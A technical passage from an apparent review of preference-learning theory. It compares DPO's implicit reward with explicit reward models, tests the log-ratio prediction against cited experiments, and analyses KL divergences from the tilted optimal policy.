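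Most of this gain depended on the length penalty. When Zephyr trained for one round only on its own responses, labels from the unmodified implicit reward raised the win rate only to 13.32%. Adding the penalty raised it to 18.88%. The experiment therefore supports the length-penalized log-ratio more strongly than the unmodified one.

The same paper compares the rewards on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, with GPT-4o as the judge. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs. An explicit reward model with the same base model and training data agreed on 62.4%, and another, trained on 555,000 pairs, agreed on 65.6%. These results seem to contradict Lin and colleagues, but the choice of pairs favoured the implicit reward. The pairs came from the first round's training set, which matches the highest-scoring of the 16 responses with the lowest-scoring one, using the implicit reward with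 a length penalty as the score. The implicit reward is likely to make the fewest errors on such extreme pairs, whereas the explicit models were not used to choose them. A random sample of Zephyr's responses would be a fairer test.

### Benchmarks of released models

Public benchmarks cover many more models, but they don't control for the base model or the training data. In *RewardBench*'s 2024 results, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 DPO model scored 76.1 overall, while the best explicit reward model scored 89.0 with only 8 billion parameters. The smaller Tulu 2 DPO models scored lower, with 71.7 at 7 billion parameters and 73.4 at 13 billion.

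The gap was widest on test sets from older preference datasets, such as human choices between summaries. The three Tulu 2 models scored between 47.7% and 52.8% on these sets, about as well as guessing, while leading explicit reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 71.7% and 75.3%. Some explicit models had an advantage because they had trained on data from the same sources. The explicit Starling models had not, but the 34-billion-parameter one still scored 71.4%, so familiarity with the data doesn't account for the whole gap.

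Other failures occur with both implicit and explicit rewards. On one set of trick questions, where the rejected response answers a slightly different prompt, the implicit reward of the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model picked the preferred response 25.0% of the time, and a smaller explicit Starling reward model did so 23.9% of the time.

*RM-Bench* found the opposite ranking later in 2024. It tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of responses with subtle differences in content and distracting differences in style, and the DPO models were more accurate than comparable explicit ones. In 2026, *RMGAP* again found explicit models more accurate. Each of its items has four responses in different styles and a prompt that calls for one of them. The explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family picked the right response in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model with the same base.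 The explicit model ranked the right response above all three others 39.3% of the time and the DPO model did so 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

These rankings depend on which released models a benchmark includes and how the two responses in each pair differ, so they can't show whether the log-ratio itself causes a low score.

### Why the exact wording matters

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause in the training process. They asked how one training step on a pair, with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, changes the reward of some other response y′ to a prompt x′. To keep the algebra simple, they assumed that training leaves the hidden representations fixed. Write h for a hidden representation. For an explicit model, the change is

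Δr(x′, y′) = η g ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, g is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model orders the pair wrongly, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. Hidden representations tend to capture meaning, so if y′ means much the same as the preferred response, its reward should rise even if the two share no words.

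The implicit reward changes in a more complicated way. Its update is a sum over every combination of a token a in y′ and a token b in the training response. Each term multiplies the inner product of the representations just before the two tokens by a coefficient

ρ = 1[a = b] − p(a) − q(b) + Σ p(v) q(v), summed over all tokens v

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, p is the policy's next-token distribution at b's position, and q is its distribution at a's position. The update adds these terms for the preferred response, subtracts the corresponding terms for the rejected one, and multiplies the total by ηgβ².

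If the two tokens match, ρ is positive, and the implicit reward behaves much like the explicit one. If they differ but each would be likely in the other's place, ρ is usually negative, so training on a preferred response can lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase.

Suppose, for example, that the only possible responses to a prompt are the single tokens "yes", "sure", "no" and "never", with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and that the training pair prefers "yes" to "no". A small training step raises the score of "yes" before the softmax and lowers that of "no" by the same amount. If that amount is one unit, the log-probability of "yes" rises by about 0.7 units and that of "no" falls by 1.3. Those of "sure" and "never" both fall by 0.3, because the probabilities must still add up to one. The log-ratio of "sure" is therefore still equal to that of "never", although "sure" means the same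 as "yes".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token responses and fixed hidden representations. If neither token in a test pair appeared as a response in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, no matter how long training lasts or how well the model fits its training pairs. An explicit reward model can order such pairs correctly if the hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones. Real responses are longer and real training changes the representations, so the theorem's conclusion may not hold in practice.

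### The paraphrase experiment

In their first experiment, Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts with short responses, updating all the parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement, with endings such as "the answer is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. The researchers then tested the models on the original responses and on paraphrases.

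Both kinds of reward reached an accuracy of 1 on the original responses, including on 40 new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models still had an accuracy of 1, while the implicit reward's accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

An accuracy near zero is much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and means that the log-ratio was higher for disagreement in almost every paraphrased pair. The wording may explain this. The paraphrases that express agreement start with "My response would be", and two of the four rejected responses in training start with "My judgement". Training lowers the probability of "My" as a first word, which lowers the log-ratio for the agreeing paraphrases. Different paraphrases might therefore have given an accuracy closer to 50%. Either way, the policy had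 learned to favour particular strings rather than agreement in general.

### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

The larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. One set of runs trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the other on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of maths problems. For the UltraFeedback runs, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models and three runs of each.

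| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Same, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Same, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Same, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
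| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 47.5 |

The explicit models were more accurate wherever the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. The gap was largest between the two maths datasets, where the implicit reward was only about as accurate as guessing. RewardBench's maths pairs compare human answers with faulty ones from language models, so part of the explicit models' 98.8% accuracy may come from recognising whether a human or a model wrote the answer.

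When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit reward was at least as accurate as the explicit reward model on most test sets. After training on chat data, it was 22 points more accurate on RewardBench's maths pairs and 8 points more accurate on code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The advantage may not be general. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of maths and code. After training on Arena, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit model 62.0%, but after training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7% and the explicit model 83.0%.

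The two studies also disagree about held-out pairs from the training dataset. Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap, while Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. A likely reason is that Lin and colleagues trained on more data. Their datasets had tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, which cover far more of the wording that turns up in a test than the 2,000 pairs Razin and colleagues used. Neither study tested this explanation by varying the size of the training set.

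Razin and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations by training variants of Llama-3.1-8B. An explicit reward model variant averaged the hidden representations of all response tokens, to test whether the intermediate ones were misleading. An implicit reward model variant had no reference model. Each behaved like the standard model of its type.

The implicit reward's weakness seems to come from using the probability of the response itself as the score. A third kind of reward model also uses next-token probabilities, but does better. The language model is given a prompt and a response and asked whether the answer is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the reward. Like the explicit models, this one had perfect accuracy on the short paraphrases. After training on UltraFeedback, its accuracy averaged 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated pairs, against 60.2% for the implicit reward.

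### Whether a model must be able to generate what it can rank

Lin and colleagues mention a rival explanation for the gap, the conjecture that DPO's task is harder because the model has to learn to generate good responses, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. If so, the implicit reward should do worst on problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the preferred response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit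 reward model did so 98.0% of the time. When the same DPO-trained model had to generate routes, none were correct, even for the training networks.

The theory of the tilted distribution explains how this is possible. Suppose every correct response has reward δ and every other response has reward 0. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β)/Z. Z is greater than 1, so the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 148 if δ/β is 5. If the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts, the optimal policy answers correctly at most about once in 6,700, even though its log-ratio ranks every correct response above every incorrect one.

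This policy is the exact optimum for its reward, and Razin and colleagues use it to prove that a policy can rank responses accurately without being able to generate good ones. Reward accuracy depends on the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's, while generation depends only on the policy's probabilities. So a policy's failure to produce good responses is not evidence against the prediction, and high reward accuracy doesn't mean the policy's own responses are good.

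### What reward accuracy shows about the prediction

Reward accuracy concerns order alone, so it can't test the straight line or the slope in the prediction.

High accuracy on the training pairs is weak evidence even about the order, because DPO training directly optimizes for the right order on those pairs. The held-out pairs are more informative, but they jointly test whether the policy's log-ratios follow a reward and whether that reward is the one behind the labels. Low accuracy shows that the policy is optimal for something other than the labellers' preferences. It can't refute the formula, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. In the paraphrase experiment, the training pairs were equally consistent with a reward for agreement and a reward for a few particular phrases, and DPO learned something closer to the second.

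On Razin and colleagues' held-out UltraFeedback pairs, explicit reward models picked the preferred response 75.2% of the time and the implicit reward only 64.6%. Both used the same training data and labels, so noisy labels can't explain the gap. But the explicit models only estimate an unknown reward, and a preference label doesn't record how much better the preferred response was. An error on a near-tie therefore counts as much as an error on a pair with a large difference in quality. If a program scores the responses and those scores determine the labels, a tester can tell these errors apart and compare the log-ratios with the reward itself.

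## Testing the size of the shift in preference-trained models

A single preference label shows which of two responses has the higher reward, but not by how much. If many people judge the same pair, the Bradley–Terry model converts the share who choose each response into a reward difference. The theory then predicts how much fine-tuning should change the relative probability of the two responses.

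### From a rater share to a probability ratio

Let α be the share of raters who prefer y₁ to y₂. The Bradley–Terry model sets α = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), and solving for the reward difference gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(α/(1 − α))

At the optimum, the log-ratios of the two responses differ by this amount divided by β. Writing out the log-ratios and taking exponentials gives

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

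*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves this formula for both DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, so the odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. With a β of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability ratio of y₁ to y₂ by 2.33. With a β of 0.1, the factor is 2.33 to the tenth power, or about 4,780, a shift of 8.47 in the log of that ratio. With a β of 10, the factor is 1.09.

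At small β, the prediction is very sensitive to errors in α. With β at 0.1, a share of 65% gives a factor of about 490, and a share of 75% gives about 59,000. With 100 raters per pair, the standard error at a share of 70% is almost 5 percentage points, which leaves the predicted factor uncertain by about ten times in either direction. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by averaging the log-probability shift over many pairs or by training with a larger β.

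### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, which compares the two responses' probabilities under the policy alone, whereas reward accuracy compares their log-ratios. The two measures can disagree even for a policy that fits the theory exactly.

Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40, perhaps because the preferred response is longer. With an α of 0.7 and a β of 0.1, the optimal policy shrinks this gap from 20 to about 11.5. The preferred response has the higher log-ratio, so the pair counts towards reward accuracy. But the policy still gives the rejected response about 100,000 times the probability of the preferred one, so the pair counts against ranking accuracy. If the preferred response instead leads by 20 under the reference and training cuts its lead to 15, the policy ranks the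 pair correctly, but the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response.

Chen and colleagues chose ranking accuracy because people use text sampled from the policy, not from the ratio. This is reasonable for studying what a model will generate. Ranking accuracy tests the prediction only when compared with the value that the formula gives for the same reference model, shares and β.

### The alignment gap

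Chen and colleagues made that comparison and called the shortfall the alignment gap. They used the validation data of Alpaca Farm, which contains prompts with pairs of responses and four human votes on each pair. For each model, they calculated the ranking accuracy of an ideal policy at β values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, because developers often don't publish the β they used. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the minimum, median and maximum ideal accuracy over the five values. The normalised figures use the average log-probability per token.

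| Model | Scoring | Observed | Minimum ideal | Median ideal | Maximum ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | Whole response | 42 | 90 | 99 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | Normalised | 54 | 86 | 98 | 100 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | Whole response | 42 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | Normalised | 53 | 87 | 97 | 100 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | Whole response | 40 | 67 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | Normalised | 54 | 73 | 73 | 97 |
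| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Whole response | 40 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Normalised | 53 | 87 | 97 | 100 |

The gaps from the median ideal range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Several things other than real models missing the optimum could explain these gaps, so they are weaker evidence of a miss than they appear to be.

None of the four models learned from these votes. Zephyr and Tulu 2, for example, learned from GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback. A policy could be exactly optimal for GPT-4's preferences on its training prompts and still rank Alpaca Farm responses incorrectly. The gap therefore combines optimisation errors, differences between the training preferences and these votes, and failures to generalise to new responses.

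Four votes also give a poor estimate of α. When all four raters agreed, the estimated share was 100% and the predicted factor was infinite, so Chen and colleagues gave the losing response a share of 0.1%. At a β of 0.1, this makes the predicted shift in log-probability 69. If the true share is 70%, all four raters will still choose the favoured response 24% of the time, when the correct shift is 8.47.

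The ideals themselves seem too high. The formula applies to the probabilities of whole responses, but the normalised ideal applies the same factor to per-token averages. For two responses of 200 tokens, an α of 0.7 and a β of 0.1, the optimal policy changes the ratio of these averages by a factor of about 1.04, but the calculation uses a factor of 4,780. The whole-response ideals seem too high for a different reason. At a β of 10, even a unanimous vote only doubles the odds. Zephyr's SFT model ranked 41.5% of pairs correctly, so an ideal of 90% at that β would require it to have ranked almost half of all pairs wrongly, with probabilities that differ by a factor of less than 2. Whole responses rarely have such similar probabilities, since a single word can make a larger difference.

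The comparison with the reference models is more informative because it doesn't depend on the ideal. DPO left overall ranking accuracy on these pairs almost unchanged when whole responses were compared, moving it from 41.5% to 42.1% for Zephyr and from 41.9% to 42.1% for Tulu 2. The log-ratios could still have moved by the right amount if the reference models' errors were too large for a shift of that size to reverse.

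### How often DPO reverses the reference's order

Chen and colleagues also trained their own models, which removes the mismatch in data. They ran DPO on HH-RLHF three times each with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 training pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, Pythia had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that its reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model began to overfit.

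They support this measurement with a theorem that gives the loss needed to rank a pair correctly. Let c be the reference's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the preferred one. The policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). At the start of training, the loss is 0.693 on every pair. If β is 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.127 to reverse the order when c is 20, and to 0.007 when c is 50. The theorem doesn't prove that reversals are rare, because training may still reach the required loss.

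It also shows that some wrong rankings should survive. A policy with the correct tilt for a 70% share has a loss of −log 0.7, or 0.357, on a vote for the preferred response. When c is 20, the loss must fall to 0.127 to reverse the ranking, so the theory predicts that the order stays wrong.

In one of the hardest training pairs, the preferred response is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN service and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short response a log-probability 457.6 higher. At a β of 0.1, the optimal policy would reverse this order only if fewer than about one rater in 10²⁰ preferred the short response. After training, the average loss on this pair was 3.05, far above the starting value of 0.693, so the policy had shifted in the wrong direction, raising the probability of the rejected response relative to that of the preferred one.

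### What a low loss leaves open

For each pair, the DPO loss depends only on the margin, which is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Two policies with the same margins have the same loss, even if they assign different probabilities to other responses.

In the earlier three-response example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the dataset compares only A with B, in unlimited numbers and with votes in the correct proportions. The DPO loss is then lowest when B is 1.63 times as probable as A, whatever the probability of C. The tilted distribution, with probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, meets this condition, but so does a policy with probabilities of 0.376, 0.614 and 0.010, which almost never gives the best response, C.

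Adding comparisons between B and C would fix all three probabilities. In general, fixing the probabilities of all the responses to a prompt requires pairs that connect them, directly or through a chain of comparisons. Many datasets have one pair per prompt, so they connect only two of a vast number of possible responses. The loss doesn't constrain how probability is divided among the rest, which depends on how the network generalises.

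Single labels cause a second problem. With one vote per pair, the preferred response has 100% of the recorded vote, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the minimisers of the loss then don't depend on the reference model, for any value of β. A policy that gives every rejected response zero probability minimises the loss, so the KL penalty in the derivation no longer has any effect.

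A loss can therefore be too low. If the true share is 70% and β is 0.1, a policy with a loss of 0.1 on the majority's label has shifted the log-probabilities by 22.5 instead of 8.47. It has multiplied the odds by about 6 billion instead of 4,780.

In practice, training stops before the margins become infinite. Hu and colleagues attribute the reference model's remaining influence to early stopping, weight decay and other constraints on learning. Similar prompts with conflicting labels can also have much the same effect as conflicting labels on a single pair. But none of these mechanisms sets each pair's margin to log(α/(1 − α))/β, so showing that the margins match this formula would require separate evidence.

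Label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε, makes the optimal reward difference finite. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) proves that the difference then converges to log((1 − ε)/ε). The proof is for a separate reward output, but the same algebra applies to the implicit reward. With an ε of 0.1, every pair has a target of 2.2, whether raters were nearly unanimous or nearly split. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss, also sets the same finite target for every label. Losses that fit the reward's scale directly can give each pair its own target.

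A falling loss also doesn't guarantee better text. When Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia-2.8B during DPO, its ranking accuracy and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together at first. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy was still rising and the loss on test pairs was still falling.

### When the preferred response loses probability

The margin between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses can widen while both responses become less likely, if the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. This is called likelihood displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that both log-probabilities can fall when Pythia-410M is switched from SFT to DPO on HH-RLHF. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses a wide family of pairwise losses, including DPO and IPO, that train the model only to widen the margin.

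The direction of the shift seems to depend on the amount of data. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that training on few prompts could raise the implicit reward of preferred responses and lower that of rejected ones, while training on more prompts could lower both. One explanation is that a model with enough capacity for a small dataset can fit each response separately, but a larger dataset requires trade-offs between responses.

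Falling probability is not in itself evidence against the theory, because a preferred response may simply be the better of two poor ones, with a reward below β log Z. There is also a general constraint on the average. Over responses sampled from the reference, the mean log-ratio of any policy is

Σ π_ref(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = −KL(π_ref‖π)

which is never positive. In the three-response example it is −0.327 at the exact optimum.

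*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument, based on this identity, that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses. This holds on average if the preferred responses are typical samples from the reference model, which is plausible when SFT trained on those same responses. But individual preferred responses can still gain probability, as C does in the example even though the average falls.

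Some reports of displacement also describe a fall from a peak to a level still above the reference. In a test of DPO on models that handle both images and text, *ACPO* (2026) recorded a brief rise in the implicit reward of preferred responses, then a steady decline to about +2, which means these responses were still more likely than under the reference. The implicit reward of rejected responses fell to about −25. The Bradley–Terry model converts the margin of 27 into odds of about 500 billion to one, a degree of certainty that few human preferences can have.

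Where the lost probability goes matters more for the theory. At the optimum, it goes to responses with higher rewards. *Gradient-Gated DPO* instead describes a "squeezing" effect, in which probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about. A test on labelled pairs can't distinguish the two cases, so a tester should also sample new responses from the policy and score them. If the responses that gained probability have lower rewards than those that lost it, the policy has shifted in the wrong direction.

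Mathematics is a hard case because few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on maths and reasoning. It also reviews explanations for displacement, several of which attribute it to pairs whose two responses are very similar. Two solutions that differ in one step are an example, since lowering the probability of one can easily lower that of the other.

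Several changes to the training method limit the fall, but some also change the prediction. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the training objective with other measures of distance. This changes the relation between reward and probability ratio in the optimal policy, so the log-ratio of a model trained this way need not be linear in the reward.

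### When DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum

The preceding problems correspond to gaps in the conditions under which DPO has the same optimum as KL-regularised reinforcement learning:

1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the same reward that reinforcement learning uses.
2. The labels for each pair occur in the true proportions, including the minority's votes.
3. The comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt.
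4. The policy can represent the tilted distribution.
5. Both methods reach the best value of their objectives.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the ideal case of unlimited data, exact optimisation and sufficiently flexible models. Both methods can then recover the true optimal policy, though they approach it along different paths and at different speeds.

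Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, on the quality of the reference. They claim that the two methods are equivalent if and only if the optimal policy ranks every preferred response above the rejected one. By the formula for π*, this requires

log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β

for every pair. When the condition fails, they argue, reinforcement learning accepts the wrong order as the best trade-off between reward and penalty, while DPO keeps pushing the preferred response upwards. They also describe a trap. As the policy improves on a badly misordered pair, the DPO gradient shrinks, so training can stall before the order changes.

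They found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, with a β of 0.1. The reference's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the predicted shift averaged 0.20. With shifts this small, the violation rate is essentially the share of pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. In follow-up tests with deliberately worsened references, the two rates differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

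The shift may be small partly because of the units of the reward scores. A shift of 0.20 at a β of 0.1 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to a preference of 50.5%. If the labels are more reliable than a coin toss, the reward scores are not on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the true number of violations would be lower.

The proof that the condition is necessary is flawed because it counts only votes for the preferred response. It takes a pair that violates the condition and raises the preferred response's relative probability slightly above its value under π*. With only those votes counted, this lowers the DPO loss, which would mean π* isn't the minimum. But the same change would also lower the loss for pairs that satisfy the condition. If 30% of votes favour the other response, the added loss on those votes outweighs the gain, and DPO's minimum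 is at π* whichever response the reference favours. In the earlier example with a gap of 20, both methods would leave the rejected response ahead by 11.5.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid for either order. One-sided labels break the equivalence, even for well-ordered pairs. The paper is more convincing as a warning that the optimum of the KL-regularised objective may rank responses in a way nobody wants.

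Their repair, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus for ranking the preferred response higher to the objective. This bonus appears in the loss as an extra margin of γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)), where γ sets its strength. As written, the margin would be around 10⁴³ for a response with a log-probability of −100 and the γ of 0.25 used in the experiments, so the implementation presumably rescales it.

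CPO scored 32.6% on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The advantage was larger when Yang and colleagues first trained the reference model on rejected responses from 20% of the data. CPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was then 27.60%, compared with 17.23% for DPO. These results support CPO as a training method but don't test the log-ratio prediction, which CPO changes on purpose by adding its margin to the reward difference.

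Hu and colleagues reject the target itself, proving that DPO and a broad class of related losses can't improve on the reference model for prompts where it is poor while preserving its behavior for prompts where it is already optimal. They call a policy optimal when its probabilities match human preferences, so that a response preferred by 70% of raters is 7/3 times as probable as its rival.

The tilted distribution, which is the KL-regularised optimum, can differ from human preferences even when the reference model matches them. Suppose the reference matches human preferences by giving three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a β of 1, squaring these probabilities and renormalising gives the optimum, which is 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. By Hu and colleagues' standard, this change damages a perfect model, but it is exactly what the theory predicts.

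Their experiments were consistent with the theory. They used these three probabilities as the human preferences and trained small policies with a β of 0.00001. DPO and IPO put nearly all the probability on the top response, as the formula requires at such a small β. Hu and colleagues' method, EXPO, recovered 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One of EXPO's two versions fits the policy's probabilities directly to the preferences and adds a separate penalty for leaving the reference. With Pythia-2.8B, both versions had higher win rates than DPO on HH-RLHF and on film reviews. There is no reason to expect an EXPO model to follow the log-ratio formula, so a mismatch would not be evidence against the theory.

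Gopalan and colleagues' work on misspecification examines the fourth condition, that the policy can represent the tilted distribution. They prove that DPO finds the closest reward the policy can express, weighting each pair's error by how often the pair appears in the data. These frequencies can change which reward DPO finds, unless the policy can express the true reward. In their three-response example, the same model with the same true reward moves in the right direction if most comparisons are between the first and second responses, but not if most are between the first and third.

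Reinforcement learning on the true reward avoids this weakness because it weights errors by the policy's own probabilities, and its optimum can't have a lower average reward than the reference. Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, under a constraint that keeps them from changing the reinforcement learning solution. The proof relies on a linear approximation that is accurate only when β is large and the policy stays near the reference.

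After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B was tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The base model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. AuxDPO's higher score is consistent with misspecification in DPO, but the extra adjustable numbers in AuxDPO could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noisy labels. A direct check would compare each model's log-ratios with a known reward.

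## Testing policies trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test than DPO because the tester knows the training reward and can compare it with the log-ratios. No published study appears to have made this comparison on whole responses from a language model trained with PPO or GRPO, or to have measured how often such a model's implicit reward is higher for the response with the higher training reward. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from estimates of how far small PPO policies were from the tilted distribution, a 2026 test that counted short answers instead of computing log-ratios, and analyses of the training algorithms.

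### How the shortfall measures distance from the optimum

The derivation of the tilted distribution π* also gave a policy's shortfall, the amount by which its training objective J(π) misses the best possible value, β log Z:

β log Z − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the identity for any policy and any reward with an upper limit. So if a network can represent only some distributions, the one with the lowest KL(π‖π*) is the best for the objective.

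The imperfect three-response policy used earlier has an objective value of 1.014, which is 0.013 below the maximum of 1.027. With β = 1, this shortfall matches the policy's KL divergence from π*, which is 0.20 log(0.20/0.179) + 0.35 log(0.35/0.292) + 0.45 log(0.45/0.529) = 0.013.

This divergence is also the average error in the log-ratio over the policy's own responses. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the average can be much smaller than the individual errors. In the same example, the three log-ratios differ from their predicted values by 0.11, 0.18 and −0.16.

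The identity is familiar from Bayesian statistics. If π* is a Bayesian posterior, as Korbak and colleagues propose, then Z is the marginal likelihood and J(π)/β is a lower bound on log Z. Variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior, adjusts a simpler distribution to raise this bound. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, classify PPO as variational inference and use statistical methods to measure how good its approximation is.

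### What each direction of the KL divergence reveals

KL(π‖π*) averages over responses from the policy π, so it changes little when the policy stops producing some good responses. KL(π*‖π) averages over responses from the optimal policy π* and rises steeply when this happens.

Suppose π* divides its probability equally between two kinds of solution, but the policy produces the second kind only once in a million responses. If the relative probabilities within each kind match those under π*, KL(π‖π*) is only 0.69, while KL(π*‖π) is 6.2. If the policy never produces the second kind, KL(π‖π*) is still 0.69, but KL(π*‖π) is infinite. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* derives general formulas for two such non-overlapping groups. When β is 0.1, the training objective is only 0.069 below its maximum, so restoring the missing solutions would improve it very little.

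A regression on the policy's own samples would not detect this failure. Every solution of the first kind has a log-ratio 0.69 above its predicted value. The fitted constant includes this offset, so the line has the correct slope and every residual is zero. Samples from the reference model would reveal the failure if they included solutions of the second kind.

Divergences from the reference are easier to measure than divergences from π*, but harder to interpret. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that raising β sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref) but reduced KL(π_ref‖π) much more slowly, which it attributes partly to policies dropping some of the reference's responses. The two directions can differ widely even at the exact optimum, so a gap between them isn't itself evidence against the theory. For example, if the reference answers correctly half the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong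 one, and β is 0.1, then KL(π*‖π_ref) is 0.69 and KL(π_ref‖π*) is 4.31.

Doubling β in this example lowers the divergences to 0.65 and 1.81, so KL(π_ref‖π*) falls faster. *ARMOR* found the opposite, which suggests that the policies it tested were some distance from the optimum, although the pattern can differ for other success rates and values of β.

### Why both directions need log Z

With ℓ again standing for the log-ratio of a response, substituting the formula for π* into the two divergences gives

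KL(π‖π*) = log Z + average of (ℓ − r/β) over the policy's responses

KL(π*‖π) = −log Z − average of (ℓ − r/β) over responses from π*

Adding KL(π‖π*) and KL(π*‖π) cancels the log Z terms, so a tester with samples from π* can estimate the sum without knowing Z. Estimating either divergence alone requires log Z. If the estimate of log Z is too low, the estimate of KL(π‖π*) will be too low and that of KL(π*‖π) too high by the same amount.

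The simplest estimate of Z is the average of exp(r/β) over samples from the reference. It works poorly when high-reward responses are rare. Suppose one reference response in a million is correct and earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and β is 0.05. Z is then about 486 and log Z is 6.19. A sample of 1,000 responses has only a 0.1% chance of containing a correct one, so the estimate of log Z will almost always be 0.

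### Bounding log Z with twisted sequential Monte Carlo

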